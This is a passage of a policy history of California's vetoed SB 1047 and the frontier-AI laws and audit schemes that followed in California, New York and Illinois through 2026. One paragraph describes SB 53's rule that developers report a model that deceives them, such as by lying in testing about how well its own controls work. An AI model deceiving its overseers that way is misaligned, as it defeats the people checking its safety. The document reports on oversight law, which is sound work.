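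The critics' influence is easiest to see in Newsom's demand for evidence. He refused to settle for a law "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, by which he presumably meant a study of how fast their abilities are growing and in what direction. As examples of work rooted in science, he cited the federal AI Safety Institute and his own agencies' ongoing studies of threats to infrastructure. Lofgren had told Wiener on 7 August, in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), that the tests and standards the bill relied on were badly underdeveloped. She supported rules "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", a phrase that appears word for word in the veto message. Newsom's staff may have taken it from her letter, though both could have had a common source.

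The signatories of the August veto request had gone further and called the harms "entirely theoretical". Newsom rejected that view. He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and that he disagreed with anyone who thought there was "no problem here to solve". The veto also fits poorly with his demand for evidence, because the bill's tests, published protocols and yearly audits would have produced some. Ball himself complained on the podcast that the leading labs know far more than outsiders about where AI is heading, and he wanted the government to work on transparency before trying anything more ambitious.

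Newsom disagreed with the critics about the states' role. "A California-only approach may well be warranted", he wrote, especially if Congress did nothing. Ball, Rozenshtein and Brian Chau had wanted Congress to override laws like SB 1047. Daniel Castro of ITIF praised the veto but called this remark "misguided", and warned that California "may not show the same restraint next time". In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Lofgren also praised the veto and repeated that the federal government should handle the issue.

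Newsom's veto message does not mention open-weight models, startups or liability for other people's misuse. He mentioned the Board of Frontier Models only when describing what the bill would set up, and did not suggest that the board might grow. Twelve days earlier, he had singled out the open source community on stage.

### The kind of regulation Ball feared

The day after the veto, Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that Newsom was "wise" to reject a bill that was "biting off more than it could chew". He pointed out that a rule as big as the customer checks for data centres had hardly come up in the public debate. But he spent much of the essay warning against what Newsom seemed to want instead.

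Ball worried that use-based regulation would lead officials to write rules for AI in dentistry, construction and plumbing before people in those fields had worked out what it was good for. He argued that limiting the rules to "high-stakes" uses would not help much, because American policymakers stretch such terms. Their definition of "critical infrastructure", for example, includes casinos and ballparks.

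Ball gave an example from Newsom's own administration. A 2023 executive order requires companies bidding for state contracts to report how they use generative AI on the project. He asked listeners to imagine a form that required them to list every way they use computers. A contractor might do the whole job on paper to avoid the trouble.

Rozenshtein, who had also opposed SB 1047, disagreed. He thought regulation by use was the only realistic kind. In his own profession, he said, a lawyer who drafts a brief with AI should have to check that the cases it cites exist, and other occupations will need their own rules. Ball replied that he preferred "conduct-based" regulation, which starts from existing law and adds to it only where experience has revealed a gap, such as malicious deepfakes in some states. He admitted that nobody else had adopted the distinction.

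SB 1047 would have applied mainly to a handful of companies that could afford lawyers, while use-based rules could reach every business that adopts AI. Progress advocates want AI to spread through the economy, so they might well have more to lose from use-based rules than from the bill they had just defeated. Newsom was already signing other AI bills. Roll Call (2024) quotes a lawyer who counted 17 that year, on matters such as deepfakes and data transparency. The Office of the Governor of California (2024) also listed laws on watermarks and performers' digital likenesses. Castro approved of the narrow bills, so not every critic shared Ball's alarm.

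### Did Newsom mean it?

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander dismissed Newsom's explanation as nonsense. Opponents had demanded guarantees that the bill would leave small models alone, and supporters had gladly given them. He doubted that anyone wanted to reject the bill for being too easy on small models. Mowshowitz agreed. He did not believe that a lower threshold would have made Newsom more likely to sign, and he noted that the governor had been worrying about the bill's chilling effect less than two weeks before. On the podcast, Rozenshtein called the message "extremely puzzling" and Ball called it "very confusing".

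Rozenshtein was puzzled that Newsom praised innovation and then faulted the bill for not going far enough. Newsom may have meant that size is a poor guide to danger, which would make the two positions consistent, because a rule based on size can be both too narrow and too broad. If a city sent fire inspectors only to buildings of more than twenty storeys, for example, they would miss a small fireworks factory and waste their time in a tall office block full of sprinklers. Strange Loop Canon similarly suggested that Newsom accepted early regulation but objected to regulating general capabilities instead of usage.

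Even without the bill, developers must take reasonable care under existing tort law, as Kohler and Klaus (2024) pointed out in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*. They thought the amended bill would mostly have spelled out what that duty involved. Newsom had just asked Fei-Fei Li and other experts to help design better rules, and he could reasonably think that the state had time to try again.

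Alexander considered a version of this defence and was not persuaded. One of his sources thought Newsom might mean that if a company adapts OpenAI's model for paralegal work, that company should bear most of the responsibility for safety. Alexander replied that this fails to address the reasons for the bill, such as bioterrorism. If al-Qaeda adapts Meta's model for terrorism, a rule about uses applies only to al-Qaeda, which is unlikely to comply with Californian regulations. Alexander's argument is the better one. Rules about uses work on hospitals and law firms because those organisations have licences and money to lose, and Newsom did not explain in his message how to deal with users who don't.

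Wiener told KQED (*California Blinks*) that the governor's office had not engaged with his office while the bill was going through the legislature. If Newsom had wanted the bill to cover dangerous small models, he could have asked for an amendment, or signed it and extended it the following year. His remarks at Dreamforce are probably a better guide to what worried him than the veto message, even though the message is coherent on its best reading.

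### Who lobbied him

Business groups formally asked Newsom to veto the bill throughout the late summer. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote on 6 September that the bill demanded "unrealistic guarantees". The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) made the same request on 12 September.

The pressure from Congress was more unusual. On 15 August eight House Democrats from California (Lofgren, Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa) asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. They thought it unreasonable to expect developers to completely control how people use their products. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* described the letter as a rare step into state politics. Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) reported that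 Lofgren also personally contacted state legislators before a key vote. Ball said he knew of no federal policymaker who had spoken up for the bill.

Nancy Pelosi, who is close to Newsom, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" in a statement quoted by Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024). She praised Newsom less than an hour after the veto. Her motives are uncertain. Politico reported that many people saw her statement as an attempt to undercut Wiener, who might run against her daughter to succeed her in Congress. Pelosi told KQED that her position had "nothing to do with elections". Alexander also wondered whether her investments in AI companies had influenced her, but offered no evidence that they had.

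Three wealthy technology investors come up in most accounts of the veto, and the evidence about them varies:

- **Ron Conway** fought the bill, according to Politico, and had supported both Newsom and Wiener in the past. He gave more than $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against a recall election in 2021, the Los Angeles Times reported. Alexander puts the gift at $200,000 and infers that Newsom owed him favours, though he admits that he doesn't fully understand why Conway cared about the bill.
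- **Garry Tan** of Y Combinator also fought the bill, and thanked Newsom afterwards.
- **Reid Hoffman**, a major Democratic donor, is a weaker case. Alexander calls him an influential opponent and refers readers to Politico, but Politico's article reports only that Hoffman praised Newsom's "leadership" after the veto.

Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a Newsom confidant, as a lobbyist, according to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*. Meta and Google together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying the state in the first half of 2024, though that also covered dozens of other policies. More than 125 actors, producers and other entertainers signed a letter asking Newsom to approve the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), and over 4,000 supporters called his office in September.

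None of this proves that a donor or an ally changed Newsom's mind. Catie Stewart, a consultant who used to work for Wiener, told Politico that a governor who might run for president would be scared to anger technology donors. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, mentioned California's budget, which depends on income tax from an industry with very uneven profits. Newsom's spokesman denied that the governor treats the industry as a friend or an enemy. That year Newsom signed a law restricting "addictive feeds" for children, which Chamber of Progress and NetChoice had opposed. For the second year in a row, he also vetoed a bill that would have required human operators in self-driving trucks.

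The political scientist Thad Kousser told KQED that a veto may have looked like the cautious choice, because few people in Sacramento could judge what the bill would do to the AI industry and many people in the industry were telling them the bill was dangerous. This explanation fits Newsom's remark about the last person on the call.

The legislature did not override the veto, which would have required a two-thirds vote in both houses. The Senate had passed the final text with 30 votes, three more than an override needed, but the Assembly had passed it with 48, six too few.

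### The stock market test

Newsom announced the veto on a Sunday. When markets opened, the four AI-related stocks Alexander checked rose no more than the Nasdaq on average, which he took as a sign that investors had expected almost no damage from the bill.

Let *p* be the probability investors gave to the bill becoming law, and *D* the share of a company's value that the law would have destroyed. If the company is worth *V* without the law, its price before the veto should be *V*(1 − *pD*). After the veto the price should rise to *V*, a gain of *pD*/(1 − *pD*), which is close to *pD* when *D* is small. The table sets *p* at 33 percent, the prediction markets' figure.

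| Damage if signed (*D*) | Expected rise after the veto |
|---|---|
| 3 percent | 1 percent |
| 10 percent | 3.4 percent |
| 30 percent | 11 percent |

Share prices move for many other reasons. Suppose that the average of these four shares typically drifts one percentage point away from the index in a day. A rise of 1 percent would then be normal, and only damage of about 6 percent or more would clearly stand out. For a company worth $1 trillion, damage of 3 percent is $30 billion, so the test could miss a very large loss. The test does count against the most extreme predictions, because a gain of 11 percent would have been hard to overlook.

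The bill's odds on the prediction market Polymarket had fallen earlier, from 46 to 20 percent on the day Newsom spoke at Dreamforce, and AI shares did not visibly react then either. But with *D* at 3 percent, the expected gain was only 0.8 percent.

Alexander's choice of companies is another problem. His four did not include Meta, which had the most to lose from any rule that discouraged publishing weights. Two of them, Alphabet and Microsoft, might have gained if the law had held back smaller rivals. Most AI startups have no share price, so Alexander relied on their chip supplier, Nvidia, which rose by less than the Nasdaq. But if startups bought 5 percent of Nvidia's chips and the bill had halved their purchases, Nvidia would have lost about 2.5 percent of its sales. By the same formula, the veto would then have added less than 1 percent to Nvidia's share price, even though the bill would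 have been a disaster for the startups.

Newsom had also promised further legislation in his veto message. Investors who believed him would have thought a Californian AI law less likely but still possible, so any rise would have been smaller still.

Alexander drew a comparison with Uber, whose shares he says rose 35 percent after California's voters rolled back rules on gig workers. One state's law can clearly move a share price, but those rules threatened most of Uber's business because they affected how it employed its drivers. SB 1047 would have added safety work and some legal risk to a few very large models.

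### How much did progress advocates have to do with it?

There is no public evidence that Ball or any other writer in the progress movement influenced Newsom directly. The people he is known to have listened to were politicians, donors and executives. Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, interviewed Newsom at Dreamforce and is godfather to Newsom's oldest child. Fei-Fei Li had interviewed him on stage earlier in the year.

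Progress advocates' arguments may have reached Newsom indirectly. The R Street Institute, where Adam Thierer works, signed the August veto request. Ball had also been writing about Newsom's worry, open source, since February, but by September Li, Lofgren, Andrew Ng and Andreessen Horowitz had all made the same argument, so nobody can trace it to a single source. Lofgren's sources suggest a different route, since her letters of 7 and 19 August cite academic papers, a federal report, the Mozilla foundation and news stories, but no progress writer or think tank.

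Newsom would probably have vetoed the bill without the progress movement's help, because so many powerful people in his own party and state opposed it. The movement's writers may have had more effect on the text that reached him. Legislators had removed the equal-capability clause, the perjury penalty and the Frontier Model Division, all of which Ball had attacked. He shares the credit, though, because legislators kept the division and the perjury penalty for months after he criticized them and removed them only after Anthropic asked.

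## Did the camps find terms for cooperation after the veto?

The day after Newsom's veto, Dean Ball suggested in Hyperdimensional that the two camps could work together by breaking SB 1047 into smaller pieces. He named three: audits of frontier models, protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, and some kind of transparency requirement. If people put real effort into any one of these, he wrote, "something sensible would emerge". He left out liability, the part of the bill he had fought hardest. Less than two years later, state laws covered all three pieces.

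### A deal or a popular front

Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, which has ties to effective altruism, had asked on X whether people worried about extinction should instead join a "popular front" behind one big AI bill. The bill would combine SB 1047 with rules on disinformation, AI ethics and the concerns of unions and actors.

Wiblin had put this as a question, but Ball took it as a threat of revenge. He warned that AI safety could turn into "just another generic left-wing cause". He admitted that the strategy might well succeed, since the public was wary of AI and politicians were eager to regulate it. But he objected that the safety groups would give up their optimism about technology in order to succeed, and he called the proposed coalition an "unholy alliance".

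Scott Alexander answered in Astral Codex Ten that the United States had allied with the socialist Soviet Union to defeat the Nazis and had stayed capitalist and democratic. He proposed comparing what Ball and the socialists were offering and taking the better deal, but he was sceptical of Ball's offer. He wrote that legislators had already watered the bill down, and that the big companies had ignored the concessions and kept predicting disaster. He asked whether any opponents would support a slightly weaker bill, and thought it was up to Ball to produce them. Until then, he had some sympathy for a socialist who replied that the bill "already was the compromise."

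Alexander described the offer as coming from Ball "and his allies in Big Tech", but Ball had spoken only for himself and promised nobody's support. Alexander's question about the hidden group was still a good one, and the bills of the next two years partly answered it.

Ball also found a partner among the people most worried about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had gradually lost hope that the company would handle very powerful AI responsibly. Later that year, he and Ball appeared on an episode of The Cognitive Revolution, *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, which covered two of the three items on Ball's list.

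### Actors and socialists

The popular front had some precedent, because SB 1047 had already attracted support from Hollywood and the left. Alexander thought the letter from SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, came from people who feared that AI would copy their voices and take their jobs, and who would support almost any bill against AI. This agrees with Ball's view of the actors. But a later open letter from people in show business dealt more specifically with existential risk, and a few individual supporters had been interested in the subject for longer. Alexander describes the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt as a long-time effective altruist. Another supporter, Adam McKay, had directed *Don't Look Up*, a film about people who ignore an approaching comet.

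In the socialist magazine Jacobin, Garrison Lovely summed up the fight over the bill as "capitalism versus humanity". Lovely is an effective altruist, so his article is weak evidence that socialists had changed their minds. Alexander conceded this in a footnote, but thought it significant that Jacobin had published the article.

Nathan Robinson, the editor of Current Affairs, is a better example. He had assumed that most claims about AI were hype, partly because they came from the same people who had oversold cryptocurrency. Then he found that ChatGPT could play his opponent in a practice debate almost flawlessly, and he began to worry about engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons.

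Alexander tried to explain the new friendliness between socialists and people worried about AI. Socialists had long accused them of working for the technology companies by making the product sound powerful. He had dismissed this as an insult, but now wondered whether the socialists had believed it. If so, he thought a public fight with Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz was the best possible reply. He also thought the two groups' fears had converged, because AI had become concrete enough for people to discuss bioterrorism and inequality as well as runaway superintelligence.

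### The governor's working group

Newsom promised better rules when he vetoed the bill, and it turned out that Alexander was unfair to compare this promise to O.J. Simpson's vow to find the real killer. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li, the best-known academic critic of SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court.

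The group endorsed no particular bill. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, it recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as the first priorities, under the motto "trust, but verify". Newsom had asked for evidence about where AI was heading, and the group found some in the companies' own safety reports. A passage quoted in the Office of Sen. Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* says the evidence that models could help novices with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had grown since the March draft, as had the evidence behind concerns about loss of control.

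Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* noted that a group including Li had recommended most of what Newsom had just vetoed. The big exception was liability, which the report barely discussed. Stein and Harris (2025), in *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, called this a serious failure. They compared the working group to the studies that tobacco and oil companies used to delay legislation, and predicted that legislators would be afraid to address liability until at least 2026. They were right about liability, but their comparison with tobacco looks too harsh, because a law based on the report followed within four months.

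### SB 53 beside SB 1047

That law was SB 53, also by Scott Wiener. In June it had contained little more than whistleblower protection and the public computing cluster, CalCompute. Wiener then added the report's main recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls it the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. Encode, Economic Security California Action and a newer group, the Secure AI Project, sponsored it. The Center for AI Safety, which had co-sponsored SB 1047, called SB 53 that bill's "weaker sequel".

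Under SB 53, a large developer has to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. If a company writes that it will test whether each new model could help someone build bioweapons, and then skips a test to meet a launch date, it has broken the law. But the state doesn't tell companies what to promise, so a company that promises very little has few obligations under its framework.

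| Subject | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models that took over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model above 10²⁶ operations |
| Harm in view | Mass casualties, $500 million of damage, or comparable harm | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
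| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish it, with redactions | The same |
| Standard | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | The developer's own published framework |
| Release | Forbidden while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | No such ban |
| Liability | Damages and large fines when a violation causes harm | No new liability for harm; civil penalties for breaking the act |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None |
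| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who reveal critical risks or violations |
| Shutdown and checks on computing customers | Required | Not required |
| New regulator | Board of Frontier Models | None |
| CalCompute | A consortium plans it | The same |

The figures for harm under SB 53 come from *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a close reading of the law, posted on a forum popular with AI safety researchers.

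SB 53's revenue test makes it easier on startups than SB 1047 would have been. Suppose a new company raises $2 billion and trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations before it has sold anything. SB 1047 would have applied in full, but SB 53's main duties don't apply until the company's revenue passes $500 million, even though low revenue doesn't make the model safer. But revenue is simple to check, and using it avoids disputes over what a training run cost, which was one of the free-market coalition's complaints in 2024.

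SB 53 goes further than SB 1047 in one respect, by requiring developers to report a model that deceives them in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Wiener's office gives the example of a model that lies during routine testing about how well its own controls are working. In April 2024 Ball had described models that commit crimes on their own as science fiction. Eighteen months later, California had adopted this reporting rule in a bill he supported.

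An earlier version of the bill would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2030, to check whether they were following their own safety plans. Legislators removed this requirement late in the process, by early September 2025, at about the time they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. As Transformer pointed out, catching a company that breaks its promises now depends almost entirely on somebody inside it speaking up. Liability may partly return through ordinary negligence cases, in which courts can look at the published plans to see what careful developers do.

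### The hidden group

Ball told Transformer, with "roughly 75% confidence", that SB 53 would become law by the end of September, and it did on September 29. He doubted that the average American would trust AI companies more because they had to disclose how they reduce biological risks, but said "that doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing".

Wiblin then interviewed Ball for 80,000 Hours and asked why he had opposed SB 1047 but supported Wiener's next bill, SB 53. Ball said that by the end of the fight over SB 1047 he saw a plausible case for it, but still found its liability rules premature and disliked defining dangerous models by the computing power used to train them. SB 53 kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, despite what he called his best efforts. Then OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, and he could see that superhuman coding and mathematics were close. He had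 also come to know and understand the people behind SB 1047 better.

The dates don't quite fit his explanation. OpenAI released o1-preview in mid-September 2024, and Ball was still calling the veto wise at the end of that month, so the new model cannot have changed his mind about SB 1047 immediately. It probably took him some time to understand what the model meant, and by then he was considering a much weaker bill.

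Ball had also moved closer to the safety groups on misuse. Alexander had mocked the idea of regulating al-Qaeda instead of the company whose model it used, and Ball now mocked it too. He told Wiblin that if the answer to an engineered pandemic is that the terrorist is liable, "I look forward to suing them". He thought AI companies have some responsibility to reduce dangers that everyone has discussed for years.

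They still disagreed about timing. Wiblin wanted rules in place a couple of years before they were needed, so that the state could see how they worked and correct them. Ball thought a democratic government should mostly react. He gave the example of models that learn new skills on the job, as people do. Engineers might achieve this by letting a model process far more text at once, in which case today's rules would need little change. Or they might build a model that continually rewrites its own weights, which would pose quite different risks. Legislators who acted now would have to guess, he said, and governments seldom fix a bad guess. He might bet his own money on a forecast he was 60 or 70 percent sure of, but he wouldn't base public policy on it.

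Wiblin replied to this sort of argument that the situation will never stop changing, so waiting will never bring a moment of clarity. SB 53 avoids much of the dispute because companies must keep their frameworks up to date and can rewrite them as the technology changes. It also lets the companies decide what the new version should promise.

Other critics besides Ball came round. Li, Cuéllar and Chayes praised the law in the signing announcement from the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025), saying it moved towards the principles in their report. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, also approved of the law, although the foundation's magazine had warned in 2024 that SB 1047 would derail open-source AI. Anthropic, which had been lukewarm about the earlier bill, openly supported this one, saying it would make official what careful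 companies already did.

Alexander's hidden group existed, but it was small and wanted major concessions. Legislators had removed SB 1047's liability rules, audits and ban on dangerous releases, which was much more than a slight further weakening of the bill.

### Those who still said no

OpenAI and the trade associations kept objecting. OpenAI warned that the bill could do to AI what environmental lawsuits had done to housing in California. On 11 August 2025, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, called the company's appeal to federal leadership disingenuous because it had never said what federal rules it wanted.

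An analyst for the Chamber of Progress complained that SB 53 "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm", according to Albergotti. But a law that penalised tangible harm would have been much like the liability rules the group had fought the year before. Nathan Calvin, by then at Encode, told Transformer that "some of these folks are just never going to be happy".

The opponents were quieter over SB 53 than they had been over SB 1047. According to Transformer's sources, they made their case mostly in Wiener's office rather than in newspapers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that the Senate passed an early version 37 to 0. Ball saw the calm as good for civic life and called the bill "a good example of saner heads prevailing". He added that the delay had done little harm, since no catastrophe had happened that SB 1047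 would have prevented. That was true in September 2025, but a year is too short to test the need for a law against rare disasters.

### Transparency in New York, audits in Illinois

New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The Paypers reported in "New York RAISE Act" (November 2026) that fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Under SB 1047, a first fine could have reached a tenth of the cost of the training compute, or more than $10 million for any covered model.

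Audit requirements took the longest to pass. Illinois's SB 315 largely copies California's law but adds the independent audits that California dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and from 1 January 2028 developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must commission these audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

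The Illinois auditors will have access to whatever material they reasonably need, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). They must report whether the company has substantially complied with the law, explain any serious departure from it, assess the company's internal controls and disclose their own conflicts of interest. The Attorney General and the state's emergency agency can read the full reports. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

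Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* explains that an auditor in Illinois checks whether a company follows its own framework, not whether the framework is good enough. A company that promised to run one weak test for cyberattack skills would pass as long as it ran the test every time. SB 1047's auditors would have had an outside standard, because they would have checked compliance with a law that demanded reasonable care. The federal draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan goes further than Illinois. Its auditors would judge whether the company's precautions are adequate and recommend changes, though the June text would not require the company to make them.

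Brundage now runs the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which endorsed the Illinois bill. It opened in January 2026 with a framework for auditing frontier AI, written by 47 people. They argued that an audit is credible only if the auditors get deep and secure access to information that companies keep private. No such access was available when Ball made his list, and few people had been trained to use it. The California Chamber of Commerce and three other trade groups called the AI auditing business "virtually non-existent" in a letter quoted by the committee.

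### A critic's idea with safety groups behind it

Ball wants private organisations to audit AI companies, with the government licensing the auditors as it licenses accountants. He started writing about this a few months after the veto. Fathom, a group he is affiliated with, calls such bodies independent verification organisations and sponsored SB 813, a Californian bill by state senator Jerry McNerney to create them.

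The two sides had changed considerably between 2024 and 2026. The Alliance for Secure AI supported SB 813 and praised it for letting experts update the technical standards instead of fixing them in a statute that would soon be out of date. Encode and the Secure AI Project offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. Encode wanted the legislature, not just the governor, to choose some members of the commission that would set the standards, and McNerney agreed. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, which had been on Ball's side over SB 1047, opposed the bill. TechNet objected to another set of state rules, and the Chamber doubted that seven commissioners could know enough about medicine, banking, transport and all the other fields that use AI.

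That second objection is close to what Ball himself might have said about the Frontier Model Division in 2024. But SB 813 is voluntary. No company has to hire a verifier, and ignoring a standard does not by itself make a company liable. In July McNerney accepted an amendment under which an audit would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. Ball would like governments to consider offering certified companies more than that, such as a safe harbour from liability. In 2024 he complained that SB 1047 likewise treated a company's safety plan as only one factor among several.

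CIO Dive reported that Newsom signed SB 813 in September 2026, together with a bill that sets up a state registry of AI auditors. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office announced in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that the scheme will start on 1 January under the Government Operations Agency. SB 1047 would have had the same agency set rules for auditors.

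### Companies instead of models

Another joint proposal, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), came from Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor. They argued that the law should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. This offered a third option in the old argument between model-based and use-based regulation.

Ball has since given several reasons for regulating companies rather than individual models. Companies produce many models, and better training methods soon make any threshold obsolete. Some of the danger comes from models that companies use only internally, which rules about public releases don't cover. And if future models change from hour to hour, nobody will be able to say which version the law covers.

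The proposal deals well with one weakness of SB 1047. Suppose a company trains its best model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and a year later needs only 3.3 × 10²⁵ to build one just as good. A threshold of 10²⁶ would not cover the second model, but a rule that applies to the company would. The proposal doesn't help with a newcomer that copies the method and builds the same model on a small budget. SB 53 partly takes the company-based approach. It uses revenue to pick out companies, but requires their frameworks to cover only models above the computing threshold.

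### What people wanted by 2026

By June 2026 the federal government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model, and OpenAI was limiting access to GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Ball responded in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the country now in effect had a licensing system for frontier models, and that nobody, including the officials in charge, knew what a company had to do to get a licence.

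Ball thought the administration was right to be worried, and he blamed people around it who had spent the previous year "singing a lullaby" about the risks. Some of them, he wrote, had treated state transparency laws as a bigger threat than the catastrophes those laws were meant to prevent. He apologised for not having fought that advice harder when he worked in the White House. Marc Andreessen and others in the industry were blaming the safety movement for the crackdown, but Ball disagreed. He thought AI's progress had alarmed the government and would have done so whatever anyone said.

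Ball wanted Congress to turn the state transparency laws into a national law and add his licensed private auditors, who would check whether companies follow their safety plans and monitor the use of AI to build better AI. He gave practical reasons for keeping the job out of government. Good auditors would expect salaries and computing power that an agency can't easily provide, and European regulators might trust a private body more than one that answers to an American president. He wrote that certification could be compulsory, or the government could reward it, such as by buying only from certified companies. He called the Obernolte–Trahan draft, which contains much of this, "a giant leap from where Congress was".

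Ball was by then about to join OpenAI. *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026) reported on 19 June that the company had hired him to lead a new policy team before its stock market listing. He presented the essay as his own view and had been making the case for private auditors for 18 months, so he didn't adopt the idea because of the job. But the job means that Ball, the critic the safety groups liked most, can no longer speak as an outsider.

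OpenAI, which had opposed both of Wiener's bills, had also changed its position. Its blueprint of 2 June would write SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 into federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. In September the company backed a federal plan for compulsory independent audits, CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Brundage had complained that OpenAI had no federal proposal, and it now has one. It also has a commercial reason to support federal rules, since one national rule would suit a company that now faces three state laws.

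Some people in AI safety wanted more government oversight than Ball did. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that government examiners do most of the checking, with accredited private verifiers in a supporting role. The government would also set binding standards for safety frameworks and could issue emergency orders, subject to quick court review. Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further in a June essay quoted by the California Assembly committee. He compared frontier models to aircraft and wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of any model that failed a safety test.

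No version of SB 1047 contained a power like that. In 2024 Ball had called regulating models like aircraft a radical step, and Jason Crawford had rejected any agency that had to approve models before release. The 2026 debate was therefore about much stronger measures than the 2024 one, but its participants agreed on more. Ball, OpenAI, Anthropic and Americans for Responsible Innovation all accepted published safety plans and outside inspection. They disagreed about who should inspect and what should happen when a company fails.

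This does not establish a new position for the progress movement. Samuel Hammond had endorsed the FRONTIER Act, and the Reason Foundation had accepted SB 53. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute had signed the January letter asking Congress to suspend some state AI laws, but his signature does not show what he would accept in a federal law. The views of Tyler Cowen, Crawford and the Institute for Progress on binding rules for frontier AI in 2026 are not established.

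### Did the safety groups join the left?

Ball's fear of a popular front did not come true in the laws that followed. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 all address catastrophic risk from the largest developers, and none is the omnibus bill Wiblin had asked about.

The safety groups kept some allies on the left and found others. Economic Security California Action, which had co-sponsored SB 1047, also sponsored SB 53. Bruce Reed of Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, called SB 53 "a triumph for transparency and trust". Children Now, Mothers Against Media Addiction and Oakland Privacy registered support for SB 813. The July text of that bill reserved a seat on the commission for a workers' representative, but no union appears on the committee's list of supporters. Parents' and privacy groups were easier partners than unions, perhaps because they mostly want AI companies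 to be more careful, while a union may want its members' employers to use less AI. It is not established whether safety groups and organised labour have built a lasting alliance elsewhere.

### Election money

Some of SB 1047's opponents put their money into elections instead. In August 2025, while SB 53 was still before the legislature, two new super PACs appeared. (A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give money to candidates.) Meta set up one for California. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman backed the other, Leading the Future. Transformer described their shared purpose as discouraging AI regulation "at all costs". About a year after Brockman backed Leading the Future, OpenAI endorsed compulsory audits.

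Investors, executives and a company backed the two super PACs, and Transformer's account contains no sign that the progress movement's writers or think tanks paid for them. The amount each side spent in the 2026 elections is not established.
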